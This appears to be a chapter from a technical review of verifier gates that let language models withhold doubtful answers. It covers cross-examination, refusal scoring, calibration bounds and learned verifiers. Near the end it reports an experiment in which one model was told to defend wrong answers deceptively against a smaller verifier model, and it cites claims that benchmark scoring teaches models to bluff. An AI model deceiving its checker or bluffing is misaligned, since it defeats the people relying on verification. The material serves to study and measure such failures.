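Refusals only help if the verifier mostly withholds the wrong answers. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested this with a method called Prover-Verifier Deliberation, in which one language model cross-examines another:

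1. The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five small claims.
2. The verifier accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim.
3. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier rules again, up to 12 times.
4. The answer counts as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

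The researchers tested the system on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder set of expert questions. The last column of the table applies the break-even rule to their results and shows the range of penalties for a wrong answer in which the system should withhold only its doubtful answers. If the penalty is below that range, the system would do better to give those answers too, and if it is above, the system should refuse every question.

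| Prover and verifier | Answer rate | Precision | Accuracy on the withheld answers | Costs at which the gate helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA Diamond** | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | 1.1 to 5.3 |
| The same, with at least one challenge | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% | 1.7 to 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% | 9.8 to 36 |
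| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5-pro, up to six attempts | 75% | 97.3% | 80.0% | 4 to 36 |
| **Humanity's Last Exam** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% | None |

The two Gemini systems have about the same precision, but Flash-Lite withheld 43% of the answers, and nine in ten of those were correct. Those refusals would be worthwhile only if a user considered a wrong answer almost ten times as bad as a correct one is good.

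On Humanity's Last Exam, the answers Haiku accepted were wrong more often than the ones it didn't. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it half recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. Detecting this reversal seems to require an answer key, because computing the two accuracies requires the correct answers. The paper, however, describes the reversal as a warning sign that needs no answer key. A team that wants such a warning has to test the verifier on questions from the team's own field with known answers.

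A simpler method did at least as well with Sonnet on GPQA Diamond. The researchers drew eight answers per question and accepted the answer only if all eight agreed. This gave an answer rate of 72% and a precision of 91.5%, both better than cross-examination with a compulsory challenge, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about six. The two methods make partly different mistakes. Both approved the answer on 54% of questions, and 96.3% of those answers were correct.

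### Learning to refuse

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a verifier for mathematics problems and scored the system directly at *c* = 1. Their "honesty score" is the average of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, reported multiplied by 100. Their generator writes 16 solutions, and the verifier writes 16 critiques of each, ending in "true" or "false". The system selects an answer by a vote weighted by these verdicts. It refuses if fewer than 20% of the critiques of the solutions with that answer end in "true".

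The verifier both picks better answers and triggers refusals. The two effects can be separated because the score of a system that always answers depends only on its accuracy. For example, a system that gets 58.2% correct and 41.8% wrong scores 58.2 − 41.8 = 16.4.

| | 1.5-billion-parameter models | 7-billion-parameter models |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| Trained verifier, no refusals | 16.4 | 26.0 |
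| Trained verifier, with refusals | 32.7 | 31.3 |

Most of the gain came from refusals, especially for the small models. The small models even overtook the larger ones, which are more accurate when both must answer every question.

The comparison with other verifiers is less convincing because Yang and colleagues used the 20% threshold for all of them, and a score of 0.2 can mean different things for different verifiers. Math-Shepherd, for example, scored 11.7 with the small generator. Its accuracy of 55.8% would give 11.6 without any refusals, so it can hardly have refused any questions at this threshold. Yang and colleagues also varied the threshold for some of the verifiers, and their own still had the higher honesty score at the same accuracy, which is better evidence for it.

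### Questions that have no answer

If a question leaves out a needed fact or contains two that conflict, no candidate answer can be correct. Reasoning models tend to answer such questions anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing information and unknown answers. Reasoning training reduced refusals by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it concentrates on. Larger models were hardly better at refusing when they should.

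*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to refuse the unsolvable ones. If so, asking the model separately whether a problem is solvable might reveal that distinction.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tried this on American tax cases. They took 91 cases and made 108 contradictory versions by inserting a sentence that conflicts with a stated fact, such as saying that Alice and Bob file jointly when the text also says they file separately. Six models had to return the tax due, or nothing if the facts didn't determine it. In a second call, the same model judged only whether the facts of the case were complete and consistent. If it reported a contradiction, the gate withheld the answer.

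| Model | Refusals on contradictory cases, without the gate | With the gate | Accuracy lost on sound cases (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1.2% | 77.2% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 14.8% | 77.8% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6% | 79.9% | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.0% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.4% | 70.7% | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 78.4% | 0.0 |

For the first four models, the gate brings a large improvement with a small loss of accuracy. Without it, they returned the figure for the original case on 63–76% of the contradictory ones, as if the extra sentence weren't there. The last two models are harder to judge because they got most of the sound cases wrong even without the gate, so they had little accuracy to lose.

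Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how common contradictions are. GPT-5 mini lost the most accuracy with the gate. At *c* = 1, and if any figure given for a contradictory case counts as wrong, the gate becomes worthwhile for this model once about 6% of the cases contain a contradiction.

The check works only because the gate ignores the models' reports of missing facts. The models reported missing facts in 80% of the sound cases, often details that a strict reader could demand, such as a taxpayer's age. A gate that also acted on those reports would refuse most good questions. The four accurate models caught 95–97% of the contradictions about filing status but only 30–59% of those about dependants. Some of these dependant cases may not be real contradictions, since a taxpayer can have a child who doesn't legally count as a dependant.

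Asking the models to solve the case again was a poor substitute. Disagreement among three runs flagged only 11–35% of the contradictions, but most of the models ran at temperature 0, which makes disagreement unlikely.

### "No solution found" in research mathematics

Refusals matter in research mathematics because an expert may need days to find the flaw in a plausible proof. Google DeepMind built its mathematics system Aletheia with this in mind. According to The Decoder, one component proposes a solution, a second checks it and a third revises it, until the solution passes the check or the system reaches a limit on attempts.

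An early version let through far too many solutions. According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, it offered solutions to 212 of 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these solutions and found 137 wrong. Another 50 were correct only under an unintended reading of the problem. The remaining 13 solved the intended problem, a precision of 6.5%.

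In February 2026, an improved Aletheia attempted First Proof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that it returned no solution to four questions, either by writing "No solution found" or by running out of time. As with plans, this doesn't mean that no solution exists. Experts judged all six submitted answers correct, though only five of seven experts agreed on one of them.

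The perfect record comes from two versions of Aletheia, with Feng and colleagues using their own expertise to pick the preferred solution to each problem. Both versions answered the same six problems. One got four right and the other five, so the gate's precision without human selection was 67% and 83%. Of the three failures, one was a proof with a critical flaw, one was inadequate, and one occurred because Aletheia read a technical term in an outdated sense.

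The proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose, so a language model had to check them, which is hard at this level. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes using an agent based on GPT-5.4 to check both versions' proofs of Problem 7. The agent struggled to refute the flawed proof and failed to confirm the valid one in three runs. Part of the difficulty was an unstated assumption in the problem that specialists take for granted.

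A different system, *ProofCouncil* (2026), entered a First Proof round whose organisers appointed the referees, and submitted answers to nine of the ten problems. The referees judged six correct apart from minor revisions, asked for major revisions to one and rejected two. Repeated connection failures, not a refusal, caused the missing tenth answer.

Both systems got six problems right, but ProofCouncil also gave the referees three faulty proofs. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions if they were more reliable, because experts have little time to check them.

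### How benchmarks score refusals

Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular ones, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, can give "I don't know" partial credit, but perhaps less than it gives a fair answer that contains invented facts.

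This is the break-even rule with *c* = 0, so guessing is always the best policy. Kalai and colleagues argue that optimising models for such scores teaches them to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human ratings also encourages bluffing, because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

Scoring a gate by accuracy alone can favor a clearly worse design. In the example with easy and hard questions, returning a rejected candidate instead of refusing raises accuracy from 49.7% to 50.0% but adds 39 wrong answers per 100 questions.

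Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state a confidence threshold *t* in every question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the break-even rule solved for the penalty. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the penalty, a model can't adjust its caution to match, and the ranking of models depends on a number that the benchmark's designers chose privately. Jurayj and colleagues also ask researchers to report results under "Jeopardy odds", which penalise wrong answers and are named after the quiz show.

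Penalizing wrong answers creates its own problem, because a program that refuses every question scores zero. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, every system that Yang and colleagues tested had a negative honesty score, so that program would have beaten them all. This ranking is right for deciding whether to use the systems on such problems if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but it makes no sense as a measure of mathematical ability.

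*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore penalises needless refusals during training. If a question has an answer, the reward is 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal. If it has none, the reward is 0.3 for a refusal, or 1 if the model also correctly explains what is missing. This teaches the model to recognise unanswerable questions but not to refuse hard ones, because when it knows that a question has an answer, even a wild guess is rewarded more than a refusal.

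Refusing faulty questions and refusing hard ones need separate tests. For faulty questions, a benchmark can measure how often the system refuses them and how often it wrongly refuses sound ones, as Liang and colleagues do. For hard questions, it can score the same system under several stated penalties for wrong answers, which shows whether the system guesses even when the penalty is high or refuses even when it is low.

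## Bounding the error rate when the verifier can be wrong

The break-even rule depends on the probability that an emitted answer is correct. This is 100% with a sound verifier, but otherwise it has to be estimated from a sample, which may contain unusually few errors by chance. If 5% of a system's emitted answers are wrong, a random sample of 50 still has a 7.7% chance of containing no errors.

### Three kinds of promise

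Someone who calls a gate reliable may be promising any of these:

| Promise | What it requires | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Every emitted answer is correct | A sound verifier, such as a plan validator or a proof checker | It covers only the specification that the verifier checks |
| With 95% confidence, at most 1% of emitted answers are wrong | Any verifier, plus labelled questions like the ones the system will face | It is an average over questions, and lapses if the questions or the system change |
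| On a test set, 1% of emitted answers were wrong | Any verifier and a labelled test set | It describes that test set only |

Unit tests and model judges can support a bound on the error rate with 95% confidence, but not a guarantee that every answer is correct. If people label the answers against the original question, the bound also covers mistakes in translation and specification, which a proof checker's guarantee does not. Like a benchmark score, though, the bound describes an average, so it can't show whether a particular answer is correct.

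### Calibrating a gate

Getting from a test result to a bound takes six steps:

1. Freeze the generator, its prompts, the verifier and the retry budget.
2. Draw a random sample of the questions that the system will face, find the correct answers, and split the sample in two.
3. Run the whole system on every question, including the retries.
4. Use one half to choose the acceptance threshold.
5. Apply that threshold to the other half, and count the emitted answers, *m*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*.
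6. Compute an upper bound on the error rate. If it is below the target, deploy the system. Otherwise, refuse every question or collect more labels.

The bound in the last step is the error rate *r* at which *k* or fewer errors in *m* answers would have a probability of only *δ*, usually 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}r^j(1-r)^{m-j}=\delta$$

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. With no errors, it reduces to (1 − *r*)^*m* = *δ*. The next table gives the number of emitted answers needed for 95% confidence.

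| Errors found | Rate below 5% | Rate below 1% | Rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

A gate that answers 60% of questions needs about 500 labelled questions to produce 299 answers, in addition to the questions used to choose the threshold.

If the threshold is chosen on the same questions that are used to bound the error rate, each candidate threshold has to pass a stricter test, because one of many may look good by luck. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) finds the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. With 1,000 questions, this takes ten steps, and each step gets a tenth of the allowed 5% chance that the bound is wrong. Showing that the error rate is below 1% then requires 528 answers without an error instead of 299.

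*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to avoid this. The designer fixes the thresholds and their order beforehand, tests each in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

#### An example with Lean

In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) calibrated a system that combines a sound proof checker with an unreliable translator. For each of 378 problems from MATH-500, a small model wrote 32 solutions. A second model translated the most common answers into Lean, and the system searched for proofs. An audit of 45 statements suggests that only about 43% of the proved statements faithfully expressed the problem. For a problem whose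 answer was 129, one proof showed only that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129.

The system therefore outputs a proved answer only if proofs cover enough of the 32 solutions and the answer has a large enough lead over the strongest unproved answer. The leading proved answer was correct 96% of the time when proofs covered at least three quarters of the solutions, and 20% of the time when they covered less than a quarter.

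Bourigault and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 15% with 95% confidence and considered 125 combinations of thresholds. Meeting that target requires at least 49 emitted answers without an error if the combination is chosen on the calibration questions, but only 19 if it is chosen on separate questions. Their system answered about 21% of questions, which gives roughly 32 emitted answers from the 151 calibration questions. That is too few for the first method, which failed on all 20 random splits of the data. The second method succeeded on 12 of them.

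A better translator raised the share of problems with a proof from 28% to 79%. The stricter method then succeeded on 17 of the 20 splits, and the system answered about 48% of problems with a precision of 98%. (Majority voting alone got 91% of all the problems right, so the gain is in knowing which answers to trust.)

### Calibrate the whole loop

Suppose a designer wants at most a 1% chance of a wrong answer within fifty tries. Testing the verifier on 299 single wrong candidates is not enough to establish this. If it accepts none of them, its false acceptance rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, but by the earlier bound of *N* times the false acceptance rate, the chance of a wrong answer within fifty tries could still be as high as 50%.

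That bound falls below 1% only if the false acceptance rate is below 0.02%. Showing this requires testing the verifier on 14,978 wrong candidates without a single false acceptance. Assuming that the tries are independent lowers this number only to 14,904. Strictly, the candidates should also come from about 15,000 different questions, because candidates for the same question tend to share mistakes.

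The alternative is to run the complete gate on 299 questions, with up to fifty tries each. If it gives no wrong answers, we can say with the same 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of future questions will get one. People grade at most 299 answers, and the generator writes at most 14,950 candidates, usually far fewer.

Calibrating the full retry procedure therefore takes much less work than calibrating a single check. It also accounts for anything that makes later tries differ from earlier ones, such as feedback or near-duplicate candidates. A team using a panel of judges doesn't need to know how correlated the judges' errors are. But the result holds only for that exact procedure, so a team that raises the retry budget from fifty to a hundred has to calibrate again.

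An error-rate guarantee can fail if the system selects answers differently after calibration. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) calibrated thresholds on single solutions to school mathematics problems, then had the system pick the highest-scoring of up to 32. For one score, based on the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.87 to 1.52 times the target. Recalibrating on the selected solutions restored the guarantee, but in three of the four main cases the system then accepted at most 0.5% of answers.

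### Conformal risk control

Conformal methods use only the order of the scores and assume nothing about their distribution. The form of conformal risk control relevant here bounds the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) applies it to reasoning models.

Suppose each answer has a suspicion score, there are *n* labelled questions, and the target is *α*. The designer rounds (*n* + 1)*α* down to a whole number *j* and ranks the wrong answers from least to most suspicious. The system then emits an answer only if its score is below that of the *j*th wrong answer.

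This works because the system can give the next question a wrong answer only if that answer is among the *j* least suspicious wrong answers to all *n* + 1 questions, meaning the *n* labelled ones and the new one. If each of these questions is equally likely to be the new one, the chance of this is at most *j*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *α*.

With 299 questions and a target of 1%, *j* is 3, so the system may give up to two wrong answers during calibration. The exact binomial bound with 95% confidence allows none. Conformal risk control allows more errors because it limits only the average error rate over all possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can lead to an error rate above the target.

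Chen and Li trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with about 4,000 tokens per answer. Their score needs no separate verifier and measures how low a probability the model assigned to the least likely tenth of the tokens in its final write-up. They set a target of 6.5% on two problem sets and calibrated separately for each.

| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Error rate among emitted answers |
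|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 33.9% | 7.1% | 59.0% | 17% |
| Omni-MATH | 16.6% | 5.8% | 77.6% | 26% |

Without a cutoff, the model answered 30.3% of the Omni-MATH problems incorrectly, so the method removed most of the wrong answers. About one in four emitted answers on Omni-MATH was still wrong, so the 6.5% figure is not the error rate among emitted answers.

The method can't simply target the error rate among the remaining answers instead, because a stricter cutoff can raise that rate. The proof requires a quantity that a stricter cutoff never increases, such as the number of wrong answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to quantities that can increase by measuring how much one extra question can change the chosen cutoff.

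A strict target also forces refusals, however good the score is. Suppose a generator would get a share *μ* of all questions wrong, and the system emits a share *p* of its answers with an error rate of at most *α*. Even if all the withheld answers are wrong, *μ* can be at most *αp* + (1 − *p*). The system must therefore refuse at least

$$1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies this rule to finding names in text. For a target error rate of 10%, a model with a 42% error rate has to refuse at least 35.6% of the time, and a model with a 24% error rate has to refuse at least 15.6% of the time. In a gate with retries, *μ* is the error rate of the candidates left after the retries.

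### Certificates that systems rarely issue

A calibration procedure with 90% confidence may issue a false certificate in up to 10% of attempts. If it issues a certificate in only 2% of attempts and otherwise refuses everything, every certificate could be false without violating the guarantee. Balaji states the general rule that the chance that an issued certificate is false is at most *δ* (here 10%) divided by the chance of issuing one.

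With small samples, most of the certificates issued can be false. In one simulation with 78 calibration questions, the standard procedure issued a certificate in 0.4% of attempts, and 69% of those certificates were false. When a certificate was false, the true error rate was typically only 4–12% above the target.

Balaji also tested seven open models with 67 to 158 calibration questions each. When the target error rate was three quarters of each model's own, the standard procedure accepted only 5% of answers on average. A version of the fixed-order test that started at a threshold lenient enough to have a chance of passing accepted 16%. A team can simulate how likely its calibration is to succeed before labelling anything, and Balaji's rough forecasts ranked the cases fairly well.

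### When future questions are different

All these calculations assume that the calibration questions and future questions are exchangeable, as if the calibration questions were chosen at random from a pool containing both. A company that calibrates on last year's support tickets breaks this assumption when it launches a new product.

Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on school mathematics to other benchmarks, such as common-sense questions and logic puzzles. In 45 combinations of model, benchmark and score, the overall error rate on the new task was above the target, and the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of them. In the 27 combinations where the overall error rate was below the target, the error rate among accepted answers never exceeded it. The error rate among accepted answers was typically 94% of the overall rate on the new task, so the threshold barely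 reduced errors.

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate on the new questions, as Chen and Li did for Omni-MATH with a few hundred labelled problems. A system can also keep adjusting while in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does not assume that new questions resemble earlier ones, and it limits how far the error rate among answers can exceed the target over a long run. This guarantee is weaker because the system may make many mistakes before it adapts.

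*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) updates its thresholds from a verifier's verdicts, including verdicts on answers that the system withheld. If checking every answer is impractical, the verifier can check a random sample instead, which slows certification. Because the method treats the verdicts as correct, an unsound verifier would distort the certified rate.

Bad labels cause the same problem in ordinary calibration. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studies this for database queries, where the usual label depends on whether the query returns the right rows. A wrong query can return them by coincidence and would then count as correct in the bound.

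### Learning a verifier that rejects every wrong trace

Calibration measures the effect of the verifier's mistakes. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) instead examines when a program can use examples to learn a verifier that is sound on most questions. These verifiers check a trace, which is the list of steps in a model's reasoning.

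Suppose the learner has to choose from a set of |*H*| possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. It can learn a verifier with an error rate of at most *ε* on ordinary traces, with probability 1 − *δ*, from

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

labelled traces. With a million possible verifiers, *ε* = 1% and *δ* = 5%, this is about 1,700. But the promise covers only traces like those in the sample. If the verifier rejects step 5, the generator will rewrite step 5 and try again, and the new trace may be unlike any in the sample.

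Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal. On all but a fraction *ε* of questions, the verifier must reject every wrong trace, including ones unlike anything in training. With such a verifier, at most a fraction *ε* of questions can get a wrong answer, even if the model can retry without limit.

The number of examples needed depends on how many correct traces a question has. If there are only a few and a reliable source supplies them all, any departure from them counts as wrong, and the formula above still applies, but to the number of questions. About 1,700 would again be enough. The proof also assumes a finite set of possible steps.

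Ordinary language rarely fits this case, because people can word a correct argument in countless ways. If the learner sees only one random correct trace per question, it can still avoid ever accepting a wrong trace by requiring every verifier consistent with the examples to accept it, since one of those verifiers is perfect. But this rule may reject many correct traces. With a million possible verifiers, the bound calls for about 690 million examples to accept 90% of correct traces on 99% of questions.

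They prove that the number of examples must grow in proportion to |*H*| in the worst case. If each possible verifier rejects a different small group of traces and accepts all the others, correct examples can only rule groups out one by one, so the learner has to see most of the groups before it knows which one is bad. Some sets of verifiers are much easier to learn. If each verifier allows a certain subset of *n* axioms, the learner can allow only the axioms it has seen in correct traces, and the number of examples grows with *n* instead of 2^*n*.

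#### Allowing a few false acceptances

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *Verify to Amplify*, show how much easier learning becomes if the verifier may accept a few wrong steps while it learns. They call accepting a wrong step a soundness mistake and rejecting a correct step a completeness mistake. The reasoning traces can come in any order, even an adversarial one. After each verdict, an expert points out the first wrong step, if there is one.

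For a million possible verifiers, one of them perfect, their results give these limits on the total number of mistakes:

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 3 | 70 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Allowing one false acceptance during training can thus prevent nearly a million false rejections in the worst case. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of accepting the wrong step, and during training an expert is there to catch it.

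The learned verifier can then improve a weak generator. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and the generator writes a correct next step half the time when the previous steps are correct. Alone, it completes the proof about once in a million attempts. With a perfect verifier checking each step and up to 11 tries per step, it completes the proof more than 99% of the time, generating about 40 candidate steps on average.

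With a learned verifier, the system outputs either a full trace or "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the share of questions that get a wrong trace has an upper bound that depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes. Completeness mistakes mostly cause refusals. The result requires that one of the candidate verifiers be perfect and that the generator have some chance of continuing any correct partial trace. On questions where the generator has no such chance, the system may refuse.

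The verifier must also train on traces that it helped to produce. If it trains only on sessions in which an expert did the checking, its training data never includes what the generator does after a wrongful rejection. In one counterexample, such a rejection makes the generator propose a bad step that almost never appears in the expert's sessions.

### Bounds that hold against any prover

Amit and colleagues require the verifier to meet the standard soundness condition for interactive proofs, which means it accepts a false claim with probability at most *δ*, whatever the prover does. The probability is over the verifier's own random choices, so the bound holds for each individual claim and requires no labelled questions or assumptions about future questions.

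A classic example is Freivalds' test for a matrix product. To check that *A* times *B* equals *C*, the verifier draws a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes far less computation than multiplying *A* by *B*. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so it passes 13 such tests with probability at most about 0.012%. That is below the 0.02% needed for fifty tries. Establishing the 0.02% rate by trials alone would take about 15,000 clean trials.

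Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this standard to a person who checks a language model's claim and sometimes slips. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the lowest chance that the person performs it correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q)$$

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes to bring the product of these bounds down to *δ*. The theorem covers one review of one fixed claim. If the model revises its answer and starts again, the chances of accepting a false claim add up, so keeping the total within *δ* over fifty reviews requires a limit of *δ*/50 for each.

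The number of checks can become impractical. Suppose a conference schedule must satisfy 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If only one requirement fails, a check selects it 1% of the time. With *c* = 0.9 and *δ* = 5%, the organiser needs 332 passes. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the conflict at most 1% of the time. In either case, the organiser would probably also reject a good schedule if checking errors tend to be false reports of conflicts.

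When the verifier is a language model, *q* is unknown, and Sedoc and colleagues say that the formal guarantees don't carry over to their cross-examination method. Zhang and colleagues tested how such a verifier handles deliberate deception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong option. They did not tell the verifier, Claude Haiku 4.5, about this setup.

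Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of the 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and had instructions to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%), a difference that could easily be chance. These tests covered only two strategies, and a model that lies better might get more wrong answers accepted.

Honest mistakes may be harder to catch than deliberate lies. In ordinary runs on the same questions, Haiku accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 wrong first answers (15%) without any change. This is probably because Sonnet's honest mistakes fall on hard questions, where Haiku is also weak, while the deception tests include easy questions too. A team that tests its verifier only with deliberate lies could underestimate how many ordinary errors get through.
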